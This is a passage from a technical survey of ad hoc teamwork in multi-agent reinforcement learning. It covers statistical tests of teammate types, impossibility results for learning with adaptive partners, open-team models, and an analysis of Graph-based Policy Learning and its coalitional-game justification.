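Efficient programs can check for a bisimulation, but only if the designer knows the true types. A designer could use these programs to test a short list of types against a larger collection of known teammates, but not to show that the list will work with a stranger. For strangers, Albrecht and colleagues recommend including a method that learns the teammate's behaviour during the game. If the method is guaranteed to learn that behaviour correctly, the set of types eventually stops being critical.

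### Testing whether a type is false

A posterior near 1 means only that the other types on the list fit worse. To find out whether a type fits at all, Albrecht and colleagues use a statistical test:

1. For each past step, draw an action from the hypothesised type, given what had actually happened up to that point.
2. Score the real and artificial sequences of actions by how well they match the type's predictions.
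3. Generate more artificial sequences, for example 50, to learn how much the scores differ by chance.
4. Reject the type if the real sequence differs more than chance would plausibly explain.

In their experiments, Albrecht and colleagues rejected a type if its p-value was below 0.01. They approximated the p-value by dividing the height of a fitted probability curve at the observed difference by the curve's peak height. For a normal curve, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a conventional p-value of about 0.0024, so rejecting a type took stronger evidence than it would in a standard test at the 1% level.

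In the crate game, even a count of lefts would reveal the problem. After 50 moves, the alternating teammate has gone left 25 times, whereas the second type would average 15. The second type would go left 25 or more times with a probability of only about 0.2%.

It would be harder to reject a type that goes left or right with equal probability. Two of the scores that Albrecht and colleagues used give every action the same value if the type assigns equal probability to all actions. The third compares overall frequencies, which match. The designer would need a score that depends on consecutive moves.

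With suitable scores, the test was right nearly 100% of the time on teammates whose action probabilities changed at random and did not depend on what the agent did. This held whether the teammates had 2, 10 or 20 actions. When the test used frequencies alone, it seldom rejected false types.

With teammates that reacted to the agent, the test usually accepted true types but often failed to reject false ones. This can happen when two policies differ only in how they respond to actions the agent never takes. When the agent acted at random, it saw more of its teammates' responses, so the test was more accurate, particularly for teammates whose policies were decision trees. But in a real team, acting at random would reduce the payoff.

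### When both agents are learning

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, identified an obstacle to Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In many infinitely repeated games, if both players choose optimally given sufficiently diverse beliefs, each chooses a policy that the other was certain would not occur. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), Nachbar generalised this result by showing that three requirements cannot all hold in a large class of games: each player can learn to predict the policies it considers possible, each considers a sufficiently rich set of policies, and each chooses a policy that its opponents consider possible.

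In the crate game with two Bayesian agents, for example, each agent thinks the other goes left with a fixed probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and goes to the side it thinks the other is more likely to choose. Both therefore react to what they see, although each assumes the other does not. Adding such reactive policies to both agents' lists of types would change what each agent does, so the lists might still be incomplete.

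These two agents nevertheless do well. They start on random sides. If they match, each expects the other to return to the same side, so they stay there forever. If they don't, both switch sides, miss each other again, and are back at equal probabilities. On average they miss each other only twice before they settle.

More generally, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players can learn to play an equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play, even if they cannot predict every possible policy. They can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar considered, including coordination games. Nachbar's result is therefore less discouraging for teams than for players with conflicting interests. It also does not apply to an ad hoc agent whose teammate follows a policy already on the agent's list.

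The forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution. This is a theory of learning in which agents can have partial models instead of a probability for everything that might happen.

### Partners that can always postpone cooperation

An ad hoc agent might instead learn without any list of types. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no such method works with every adaptive partner, even if the partners forgive all early mistakes.

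In this model, Alice and Bob repeat a matrix game forever. Alice knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's policy. She compares her long-run average payoff with the average she would have earned by following the best of a finite set of policies, called experts, from the beginning. The difference is her adaptive regret. In the proof, each expert repeats a single action of its own.

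Regret is unavoidable with some partners. Bob might cooperate only if Alice's first action is left, or only if it is right, and punish her forever if she chooses wrong. Alice can't know which rule he follows before she acts, so her first move may permanently lose his cooperation.

Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such partners by requiring Bob to be open-ended. This means that whenever Alice commits to an expert for good, her long-run average is the same whatever happened before. They prove that for every N ≥ 3 there is a game with N actions per player in which, whatever learning algorithm Alice uses, some open-ended policy for Bob gives her an adaptive regret of at least

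½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The game in the proof pays 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten actions and Bob begins by choosing at random, so Alice earns 0.1 on average. What he does next depends on her algorithm:

- If Alice eventually settles on one action, there is some action that she settles on with a probability of at most 0.1. Bob waits until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he plays that action whenever she played it in the previous round, and otherwise chooses at random. Alice would earn 1 per round by always choosing it, but she will probably never find out.
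- If Alice never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He chooses at random until just after that point, and would then start to match her. She almost always switches too soon to see it. Any action would have worked if she had kept to it.

An algorithm might also decide at random whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek handle this case by choosing whichever of Bob's two policies does more harm, so the general bound is lower.

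Bob has to know Alice's algorithm in advance. The theorem shows only that every algorithm fails with some partner, not that every algorithm fails with the same one. If Bob shares Alice's payoff, he also gives up his own, so he is a strange teammate and may not even count as collaborative in the sense that Mirsky and colleagues require.

Even ordinary teammates, such as those that use fictitious play, can respond to everything the other player has ever done. If Alice has gone left 1,000 times, a teammate using fictitious play keeps going left until she has gone right more than 1,000 times. After a trial of 500 rounds, going right would seem worthless, although it would eventually be as rewarding as going left. No fixed trial length is therefore enough, although some algorithms can still succeed with such a teammate.

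There are several ways to escape the theorem:

- Bob may be "flexible", which means that the average payoff from an expert approaches its long-run value at a rate that does not depend on earlier play. An existing algorithm then guarantees Alice no regret. Best-response teammates with a fixed memory length often qualify, because they soon forget what Alice did before the trial.
- Bob's policy may be on a list that Alice knows. The theorem does not contradict the convergence results for HBA, because its Bob is designed after Alice's algorithm, including any list that she uses.
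- Bob may be limited to policies that a computer can carry out. If Alice sometimes settles and sometimes does not, the Bob in the proof may have to answer a question that no program can decide. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with all computable, open-ended partners.
- Bob may adapt only for good reasons. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest requiring his policy to be the simplest best response to some belief about Alice, but they do not give an algorithm for this case.

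Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, assume instead that the partner comes from a population whose members always do nearly as well as the best fixed action would have done against what their partner played. They also assume that when two members play each other, they very probably do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

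These assumptions are still not enough for a newcomer, because members may use arbitrary conventions, such as an opening sequence of moves that works like a handshake. The newcomer therefore first watches members play each other. Copying them completely could require a huge amount of data, because two players with two actions each can produce 262,144 different histories in the first nine rounds.

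Loftin and colleagues prove that the newcomer can learn with far less data if it copies the members only until play is close to a good joint solution, then commits to its part of that solution. Its partner, which avoids regret, will either continue as before or switch to something better for itself.

### Planning with beliefs about changing teammates

Interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning treats the agent's belief as part of the state. The value of being in state s with belief b is

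V(s, b) = max over a of Σ_o P(o | s, b) · [u(s, a, o) + γ · V(s′, b′)]

where a is the agent's action, o is the teammates' joint action, u is the payoff, s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen o. If the next state is random, the formula averages over it. The 2015 version of HBA solves this kind of problem for a fixed list of types. As early as 2003, according to Albrecht and colleagues, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier had used types in reinforcement learning and explored according to the value of information.

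If a teammate can change within an episode, the agent needs a belief about the teammate's current internal state as well as its permanent type. The agent updates this belief by applying Bayes' rule to the teammate's latest action, then adjusting for the chance that the teammate has changed since.

Suppose the teammate in the crate game goes left 20 times and then starts going right. If the agent assumes that its teammate always keeps one of the original two types, it needs to see 12 rights before it changes sides. If it assumes that the teammate switches between the two types with probability 0.1 after each move, it needs to see only two, because its belief in the first type never rises above about 0.86.

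The agent must also have a realistic model of how its teammate changes. If it assumes a switching probability of 0.1, its average payoff against the alternating teammate falls from 0.5 to almost 0, because it always expects the teammate to repeat its last move and so is wrong on every move except the first.

Exact planning over beliefs is usually infeasible, so *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks to approximate it. One network turns the history into an approximate belief about the other agent, with separate parts for lasting features and for features that change during the episode. It is trained to predict what the other agent will do. A second network chooses actions based on the state and this belief, including its uncertainty, and is trained on rewards. Training covers many episodes with different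 partners, so the agent can learn when gathering information is worthwhile.

The designer no longer has to write down the types or the rules for how they change, but has to choose the training partners. If some partners alternate, the changing part of the belief can record which side comes next. If none do, nothing in training specifically prepares the network to recognise the pattern when it first meets an alternating teammate.

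## How can a model let teammates join and leave?

Every model described so far has a fixed list of players, and its formulas depend on that list. In a stochastic Bayesian game (SBG), for example, a joint action contains one action for each player, and the ad hoc agent holds a belief about each teammate's type. If one of three rescue robots runs out of power, the game doesn't define a reward or next state for the two remaining actions. If a fourth robot arrives, the agent has no belief about its type and no way to include its action.

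A designer who knows the largest possible team could reserve a place for every agent and have absent agents play a dummy action. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020) instead made membership part of the model in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*. Their open stochastic Bayesian game (OSBG) lets agents enter or leave at any step without notice, whereas *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* draws a team once at the start of each interaction. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) revised the model and extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They also credit Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2016) with an earlier planning method for open systems, based on a simplified interactive POMDP.

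### The open stochastic Bayesian game

The model starts from all the agents that could ever take part, only some of which are present at each step. A joint action is a set of pairs, each naming an agent and its action, such as {(1, load), (2, load)} or {(1, load), (2, left), (4, load)}, with no agent appearing twice. Five agents with five actions each have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions if all of them are present. If any of them may be absent, absence is a sixth option for each agent, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 joint actions.

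| Component | Meaning | In level-based foraging |
|---|---|---|
| N | All agents that could take part | Robots 1 to 5 |
| S | The states | Positions of the robots and the food |
| A | The actions open to each agent | Move, stay or load |
| Θ | The types a teammate may have | For example, "goes to the nearest food" |
| A_N | All sets of agent–action pairs with at most one action per agent | {(1, load), (2, load)} |
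| Θ_N | All sets of agent–type pairs with at most one type per agent | {(2, nearest food)} |
| R(s, a) | The ad hoc agent's reward for joint action a in state s | The level of the item it helps to load |
| P(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | The probability of the next state s′ and the next set of agent–type pairs θ′ | Robot 2 leaves and robot 4 arrives |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9, for example |

Suppose robot 1 is the ad hoc agent and robot 2 is its only teammate. Both load an item, and robot 1 receives its reward. The transition function P then draws the next state together with a new set of agent–type pairs, such as {(4, follows the group)}. This single draw removes the item and replaces robot 2 with robot 4, whose type robot 1 cannot see.

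P can represent many patterns of arrival and departure. A teammate may leave at random or because of an agent's action, such as an opponent shooting it. P may also let a teammate's type change at any step, but Rahman and colleagues assume that a teammate keeps its type until it leaves, though it may return with a different one. In the 2020 version, P did not take the current types as an input, so a teammate could keep its type only if the state recorded it. The 2023 version corrects this. The 2024 model of Wang and colleagues first draws the new state and the agents present, then a type for each agent. It assumes that the new types depend only on the new state and membership, so it has the same problem as the 2020 version.

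In an OSBG, a teammate's policy depends only on its type, the current state and who is present, whereas in an SBG it can depend on the whole history. A teammate that learns during the task therefore fits the OSBG only if the state includes everything it has learned. Rahman and colleagues leave such teammates to future research. The OSBG defines a reward only for the ad hoc agent, so it does not require a common payoff.

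The ad hoc agent remembers the states and actions it has seen, written H, and chooses the action aⁱ with the highest expected discounted reward:

Q̄(H, aⁱ) = E[R(s_t, a_t) + γ · R(s_t+1, a_t+1) + γ² · R(s_t+2, a_t+2) + …]

This expectation covers future arrivals and departures as well as the current teammates' types and actions, so an agent may have reason to wait for a teammate that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a robot is alone and can either load a small item worth 1 or wait beside a large item worth 2 that takes two robots to load. The task ends once either item is loaded. If a helper arrives in time for the next step with probability p, waiting is worth V = 0.9 × [2p + (1 − p)V], or 1.8p / (0.1 + 0.9p). Waiting is better if p is above 1/9, though it would never be worthwhile if the team were fixed at one robot.

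### When the agent cannot see who is present

The partially observable version adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in a given state with given teammates. The ad hoc agent now remembers only its own observations and actions. Its teammates may have different sensors, which the model treats as part of their hidden types.

The agent needs a belief about four things at once: which teammates exist, the state, the teammates' types, and what they did on the previous step. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is proportional to

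P(observation | state, members) × P(state, members, types | previous situation, actions) × P(teammates' actions | previous situation) × previous belief

added up over all the previous situations the agent considers possible.

A teammate that disappears from view, for example, may have left the team or moved away. If teammates leave with probability 0.1 per step, and one that stays is out of view with probability 0.3, the probability that the missing teammate has left is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.27. The agent should therefore still plan for a teammate it cannot see.

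### Graph-based Policy Learning

The designer of an agent for this game usually doesn't know the types or the transition probabilities, so Rahman and colleagues train neural networks from experience. Their method for the fully observable game, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), has four parts.

The first part gives each visible agent a type vector, a list of numbers that summarises its behaviour so far. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, updates the vector from that agent's own features (such as its position) and from shared features (such as the position of the prey). When a teammate leaves, GPL deletes its vector. Any agent that joins starts with its memory set to zero, even if it was on the team before. This reset is harmless if returning teammates draw new types, but it would waste information if a robot had only left to recharge. GPL keeps no list of possible types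 and no explicit posterior over them.

The second part is a graph neural network that predicts each teammate's next action. It treats the agents as connected points and passes information between them. It applies the same learned weights to every point, so it can handle any number of agents. For each teammate j, it outputs a probability q_j(a_j) for each action a_j. GPL assumes that teammates choose independently given the state and type vectors, so it multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of a joint action.

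The third part estimates the joint action value, the expected future reward of a complete joint action. GPL writes it as

Q(H, a) = Σ_j Q_j(a_j) + Σ_{j<k} Q_jk(a_j, a_k)

where Q_j is the contribution of one agent's action and Q_jk is the contribution of two agents' actions together. (Rahman and colleagues count each pair in both orders, which only changes the scale of the pairwise terms.) This is a coordination graph, in which every agent is a point and every pair is an edge. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) had already used neural networks for such sums, as a compromise between expressing more interactions and generalising better. GPL uses the same two networks for all individual and all pairwise terms, so what it learns about one teammate also changes its estimates for the others.

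The last part averages this value over the predicted actions. If i is the ad hoc agent and j and k are teammates, the value of its action aᵢ is

Q̄(H, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ_j Σ_{a_j} q_j(a_j) · [Q_j(a_j) + Q_ij(aᵢ, a_j)] + Σ_{j<k} Σ_{a_j, a_k} q_j(a_j) · q_k(a_k) · Q_jk(a_j, a_k)

For five agents with five actions each, a full table needs 3,125 entries. The factored form needs 275, with 5 for each of the five agents and 25 for each of the ten pairs. With ten agents, the full table has almost 10 million entries and the factored form has 1,175.

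The agent needs even fewer entries to compare its own actions, because terms that leave out aᵢ are the same whichever action it picks. In the team of five, only 5 individual and 100 pairwise entries affect the choice. Dependence between two teammates' actions doesn't affect it, because the relevant terms use only each teammate's separate probabilities. The terms without aᵢ still matter during training.

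Suppose advancing on a prey has an individual value of −1 and waiting has a value of 0. Each teammate that advances at the same time adds 3. If the only teammate advances with probability 0.2, advancing is worth −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so the agent waits. A second teammate then arrives and is expected to advance with probability 0.4. Advancing is now worth −0.4 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.8, so the agent advances. GPL accounts for the newcomer by adding its terms to the sum, without retraining.

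To train the action predictions, GPL raises the probability of the actions that teammates actually took. To train the joint action value, it compares Q(H, a) for the observed joint action with a target

y = r + γ · max over aᵢ of Q̄(H′, aᵢ)

where r is the reward and H′ is the history one step later. It then reduces ½(Q − y)². A second version, GPL-SPI, chooses actions at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Q̄/T), where T is a temperature, and averages over them in the target instead of taking the maximum.

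GPL trains its value function on a target computed from whichever agents are present on the next step. It therefore learns the effects of arrivals and departures only through the value function, and has no separate model of how often they happen. If teammates arrive more often after training than during it, GPL's estimates of future reward may be wrong even if it predicts every current teammate's actions perfectly.

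### Interactions that pairs cannot express

A sum of individual and pairwise terms is exact only if no interaction involves three or more agents at once. For three agents with two actions each, 0 and 1, this can be checked by adding the values of all joint actions in which an odd number of agents choose 1 and subtracting the values of the rest. The result is zero for any sum of individual and pairwise terms, because each term ignores at least one agent. Switching that agent's action changes whether the term is added or subtracted but not its value, so the contributions cancel.

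Wolfpack, one of the games used to test GPL, fails this check. In this game, hunters catch a prey if at least two of them stand next to it. Each of them then receives twice the number of hunters next to the prey, while a hunter that stands there alone loses 0.5. Suppose three hunters can each step next to the prey on the last move of the game. The ad hoc agent gets −0.5 if it goes alone, 4 if it goes with one other hunter, 6 if it goes with both, and 0 if it stays away. The check gives 6 − 0.5 − 4 − 4 = −2.5.

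Level-based foraging can fail this condition too. Suppose three robots of level 1 stand next to the last item, which has level 3. They earn 3 if all of them load and nothing otherwise. If all eight joint actions are equally common in training, the best-fitting sum is off by 0.375 for every joint action. It gives a value of 0.375 when exactly two robots load and −0.375 when exactly one does. The ad hoc agent would therefore estimate that joining a single loader gains 0.75, when it actually gains nothing.

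GPL's terms depend on even less information. The term for a pair of agents depends only on the type vectors of that pair and of the ad hoc agent, and each vector comes from one agent's own features and the shared features. The position of any other robot therefore cannot change the term.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation can lower the agent's rewards in some environments. They cite *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019), which measured how well different networks could represent the values of one-shot games. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that some cooperative tasks have optimal joint action values that no sum of individual and pairwise terms can represent. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) gives an example in which the reward depends on how many of four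 agents choose one action. A pairwise graph could not learn the right values in this example, but a non-linear graph learned them and found the best strategy.

Adding terms for larger groups would make the sum more expressive but much larger. *Action-Graph Policies* points out that finding the best joint action is already difficult even with only pairwise terms. GPL avoids this problem because it controls one agent and only compares that agent's actions.

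### Tests with changing teams

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three games. Foraging took place on an 8 × 8 grid with three items, and Wolfpack on a 10 × 10 grid with prey that had learned to avoid capture. In FortAttack, the ad hoc agent helps to defend a fort. It earns 3 for shooting an attacker and 10 if the fort holds out for 200 steps. It loses 3 if an attacker shoots it, 10 if an attacker reaches the fort, and 0.1 for every shot it fires. (The 2023 article lists much smaller rewards but the same scores. With those rewards, the best score would take more than 50 hits in 100 steps.)

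Teammates stayed for 15 to 25 steps in foraging and 25 to 35 in Wolfpack, then waited before they could return. In FortAttack, agents left when an opponent shot them and stayed away for up to 80 steps. Whenever a teammate entered, the researchers drew its type at random from a fixed pool. The pools for foraging and Wolfpack had nine types each, including the greedy and teammate-aware predators from the 2011 pursuit experiments.

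Teams had at most three agents in training and five in testing. In FortAttack, these limits applied to each side. Training took 6.4 million steps in foraging and Wolfpack, and 16 million in FortAttack, with eight runs per method.

Four of the comparison methods were simplified versions of GPL that estimated the value of the ad hoc agent's own action directly. Two of them used a graph network, and the other two used an ordinary network with places for five agents, filled with −1 when empty. One of each kind also received predictions of the teammates' actions as extra inputs. The last two methods, MADDPG and DGN, trained a whole team together. The researchers then took one member and placed it with the test teammates. These were the average scores in the larger teams:

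| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-SPI | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL with Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network with predictions | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary network with predictions | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Ordinary network | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

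GPL had the highest average scores in all three games, although the Q-learning version was not significantly better than the plain graph network in foraging. Graph networks generally did better with larger teams than ordinary networks, except in Wolfpack, where the plain graph network did badly. Rahman and colleagues conclude from the training results that predictions help only when combined with a joint action value. In the larger Wolfpack teams, however, adding predictions as inputs more than tripled the graph network's score.

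Some of the comparisons give GPL an advantage. In FortAttack, the researchers could not find settings that made the ordinary network learn, so they chose settings that suited GPL and used them for every method. MADDPG and DGN had also never trained with the test teammates, while GPL had trained with the same types. But unfamiliar teammates do not fully explain their low scores. In the larger Wolfpack teams, MADDPG scored −1.15 with the teammates it had trained with and 19.20 with unfamiliar ones.

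None of the simplified versions of GPL kept the joint action value while removing the pairwise terms or adding terms for three agents. The experiments therefore support GPL as a whole but do not measure how much its factorisation helps or hurts.

Rahman and colleagues examined GPL to explain its success in FortAttack. During training, its score rose with the value it assigned to any defender shooting an attacker within range (correlation 0.85). Because all defenders share the same networks, the ad hoc agent can learn that shooting is useful by watching its teammates. The simplified versions have to learn this by hitting an attacker themselves, which is difficult for an untrained agent. This explanation is plausible, but a correlation does not establish it. Training with separate networks for each agent would have tested it more directly.

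### Larger teams or unfamiliar policies?

In the tests with five agents, the teammates came from the same pools as in training, so only the number of agents and some combinations of types were new. These results show that GPL can handle larger teams of familiar types. The ad hoc agent did not know which types it would meet in a given episode, but its networks had been trained on all of them.

In the 2023 article, Rahman and colleagues tested new policies only under partial observation. They trained eight new teammates by reinforcement learning and added them to the existing pool. If the pool still had nine older types and every type was equally likely, just under half of the arrivals would have been unfamiliar. The eight were also trained with the same algorithm and different random seeds, so they may have behaved alike.

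The ad hoc agent saw only a 5 × 5 area of a 12 × 12 grid in foraging, and up to three steps away in Wolfpack. In a third game, cooperative navigation, two agents earned a reward of 1 by standing on two distant cells at the same time. The ad hoc agent lost 0.2 if it reached one of the cells while the other was empty.

The researchers combined GPL with three ways of estimating what the agent could not see. An autoencoder compresses the history into a single vector and uses it to estimate the situation. A variational autoencoder produces a probability distribution over such vectors. A particle filter keeps a set of complete guesses about who is present, where they are and what they are doing. All three had access to the true state only during training. The researchers compared these methods with plain GPL and two methods that do not model teammates: DVRL, which uses particles to estimate the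 state, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with variational autoencoder | 0.80 | 23.32 | 0.17 |
| GPL with autoencoder | 0.76 | 23.78 | 0.24 |
| Plain GPL | 0.77 | 21.28 | 0.07 |
| GPL with ten particles | 0.61 | 18.12 | 0.02 |
| DVRL | 0.07 | 19.29 | −0.11 |
| PPO | 0.03 | 18.43 | −0.24 |

In foraging, DVRL and PPO had scored about 1 in larger teams of familiar teammates, but they lost almost all of that reward when some teammates followed new policies. The versions of GPL lost much less. In navigation, though, the autoencoder version of GPL fell from 0.96 to 0.24, so modelling teammates did not prevent a large loss when some were unfamiliar.

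Plain GPL did about as well as the autoencoder versions in foraging, probably because its recurrent network already stores information about what the agent has seen. Estimating hidden information helped more in navigation, where the agent has to infer whether a teammate is about to reach the other cell.

The particle filter was the best at estimating which teammates existed, but it scored the lowest of the GPL versions. Scores were more closely related to how well a method predicted the teammates' actions. Knowing that a teammate is somewhere on the grid helps little if the agent can't tell what it will do. This comparison used one recorded episode per game, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

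GPL was still the main baseline in 2024, when Wang and colleagues compared it with their own variant, CIAO. They trained agents in teams of at most three and tested them in teams of up to nine. In separate tests with up to five agents, training and testing shared either one teammate type or none. When they shared none, every teammate in the test was unfamiliar, which the mixed pool of 2023 could not guarantee. Wang and colleagues report that CIAO generalised better than GPL overall.

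*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) describes an experiment that changes more conditions at once. Robots pursue evaders among obstacles in new layouts, with unfamiliar partners who may join or leave during an episode. A second experiment, with drones, keeps the new partners and layouts but fixes the teams at three pursuers and two evaders. Comparing the two experiments on the same drones isolates the effect of changing team size when the partners are also unfamiliar. In the original GPL tests, by contrast, the enlarged teams included only familiar types of teammate.

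## Why should a team's value split into individual and pairwise terms?

GPL's sum of individual and pairwise terms worked well in tests, but Rahman and colleagues did not derive it from the open stochastic Bayesian game (OSBG), in which rewards can depend on the joint action in any way. In 2024, Wang and colleagues looked for a justification in cooperative game theory, which studies the groups that agents form and whether those groups stay together.

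### Affinities and stable groups

The starting point was the coalitional affinity game, which Brânzei and Larson introduce in *Coalitional Affinity Games and the Stability Gap* with a seating problem. Alice wants to sit with Bob but refuses to share a table with Chris, Bob's best friend. The host wants the guests to be happy and to stay in their seats.

In the game, each agent has an affinity for every other agent, a positive or negative number for what it gains from being in the same group. An agent's value for a group is the sum of its affinities for the other members, and an agent on its own gets 0. Affinities need not be mutual, as in this example with three agents:

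| | Affinity for x | Affinity for y | Affinity for z | Value for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | – | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **y** | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **z** | −3 | 0 | – | −3 |

Keeping all three agents together gives a total value of 4, more than any other division, but z would rather be alone. A division is stable, or "in the core", if no set of agents could form a new group in which at least one gains and none loses. The only stable division here puts x with y and leaves z alone, for a total of 2.

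Now suppose x and z each have an affinity of 1 for the other, instead of 5 and −3. The whole group still has a total value of 4, but the agents now get 2, 1 and 1, and nobody gains by leaving. Brânzei and Larson call a game symmetric if any two agents have the same affinity for each other. They prove that in a symmetric game, if the agents are divided into groups so that the total value is highest, no members of the same group would want to break away together, though members of different groups may still want to do so. They also prove that the whole group is stable in any game without negative affinities.

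Some games have no stable division. Brânzei and Larson generated 1,000 random symmetric games for each of several ranges of affinities. About 73% of the games with affinities of −1, 0 or 1 had a stable division, as did nearly all of those with wider ranges. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) proves that deciding whether a stable division exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. Wang and colleagues avoid searching for a stable division because an ad hoc agent does not choose its teammates. They treat the agents present as the group and ask how the ad hoc agent should act so that the others would prefer to stay.

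### Affinities that depend on actions

The open stochastic Bayesian coalitional affinity game adds a graph to the open stochastic Bayesian game. The graph's nodes are the agents present at each step, so it changes as agents come and go. The edge from agent j to agent k has a weight w_jk that depends on the state and the two agents' actions. An agent's "preference reward" is the sum of the weights on its outgoing edges, and the ad hoc agent's reward is the sum of all agents' preference rewards.

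Wang and colleagues consider two shapes for the graph. A complete graph connects every pair, as in GPL. A star connects the ad hoc agent to each teammate but not the teammates to each other. In a team of five, the complete graph has ten pairs and the star has four. They justify the star by assuming that the teammates do not adapt to other agents and may never have met.

They then split each weight into two parts:

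w_jk(a_j, a_k) = α_jk(a_j, a_k) + β_jk(a_j), with α_jk ≥ 0

The β parts for agent j add up to r_j(a_j), the reward j would get without the others. The α part is what j gains from acting together with k. For example, if two foraging robots can load an item of level 2 only together, each has an α of 2 when both load and a β of 0. Adding up the preference rewards of all agents gives

R(a) = Σ_j r_j(a_j) + Σ_{j<k} [α_jk(a_j, a_k) + α_kj(a_k, a_j)]

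This is GPL's formula, but for the reward of a single step. It follows almost immediately from the definition of an affinity game, which rules out interactions among three or more agents. Wang and colleagues tested on Foraging and Wolfpack, two games that can both contain such interactions.

### From one step to the long run

The main theorem extends the split from rewards to long-run values, which gives GPL's formula for the joint action value. The individual term Q_j is the expected discounted sum of agent j's individual rewards, and the pairwise term Q_jk is the same sum for the pairwise rewards of j and k. The theorem assumes that agents contribute nothing after they leave.

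The value splits into a sum because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The theorem also treats Q_jk as depending only on the current actions of j and k, but this doesn't follow, because their future rewards depend on the next state, which any agent on the team may affect.

Suppose three robots stand outside a locked store. If all three press a button, the store opens, each robot earns 1 on the next step whatever it does, and the task ends. Otherwise, the task ends with no reward. All the rewards are individual, so the example satisfies the theorem's assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing together has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and every other joint action has a value of 0. The test from the previous section gives 2.7 instead of 0, so no sum of individual and pairwise terms can represent these values.

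The theorem therefore needs another condition, for example that nobody else's current action affects what a pair will earn later. That condition is unlikely to hold on a grid where robots can block each other's way or take each other's food.

### What stability contributes

Wang and colleagues call their solution the dynamic variational strict core, the set of policies for the ad hoc agent that maximise the expected discounted total of all preference rewards. They argue that in a symmetric graph, maximising this total is equivalent to making the team stable. They also prove that a solution exists if, in every state, some joint action gives each agent at least as much as it would get alone, which the condition α ≥ 0 ensures.

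The equivalence does not hold in general. Brânzei and Larson's result is about choosing the best division into groups, whereas here the group is fixed and the ad hoc agent chooses an action. Suppose agents B and C have an affinity of 1 for each other, and ad hoc agent A has two actions. The first creates a mutual affinity of 10 with B and −2 with C. The second creates a mutual affinity of 1 with each. The first action has the higher total, 18 compared with 6, but only the second makes the team stable. Under the first, C gets −2 + 1 = −1 and would rather be alone.

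Requiring α ≥ 0 excludes this example, because C must then get at least as much in the team as alone. But Wang and colleagues also assume that individual rewards are not negative. All affinities can then be non-negative, so the team is stable whatever the agents do. Stability therefore doesn't affect which policy the ad hoc agent should choose, and the agent still just maximises the total reward.

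It is also unclear in what sense the teammates have preferences. Each type follows a fixed policy, and in the experiments teammates leave when their time runs out, however well the team is working. Wang and colleagues reply that all the agents want to complete the task but may be more or less compatible, and that the preference rewards measure this compatibility. They also assume that the ad hoc agent can influence its teammates, which is consistent with fixed policies because a fixed policy can respond to a state the ad hoc agent has changed.

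That is a reasonable use of the word, but the ad hoc agent never observes how compatible each teammate is. It sees only one reward for the team. In both versions of the example with x, y and z, the whole group's total is 4, although z wants to leave in one and stay in the other. An agent that sees only the total cannot tell the two versions apart. A designer who requires symmetry has already chosen the version in which everyone wants to stay.

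These preferences would have a clearer meaning if teammates could leave because of how the ad hoc agent behaved. The OSBG allows such departures, and the agent could learn about preferences from them.

### A convergence proof for teams that do not grow

To find the best policy, Wang and colleagues use a version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over aᵢ′ of E[Q(s′, a′)]]

The outer expectation is over the next state and the agents present in it, and the inner one is over the teammates' types and actions. The algorithm starts from any estimate of Q and repeatedly replaces the left side with the right. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a standard Bellman update, so it converges to the optimal values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 1 within 22 passes.

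The equation holds only if nobody joins the team between one step and the next, which is a serious restriction for a theory of open teams. Suppose robot 4 arrives on the next step and immediately earns 1. Its value now should be 0, because it contributes nothing before it arrives, but the equation gives it 0.9.

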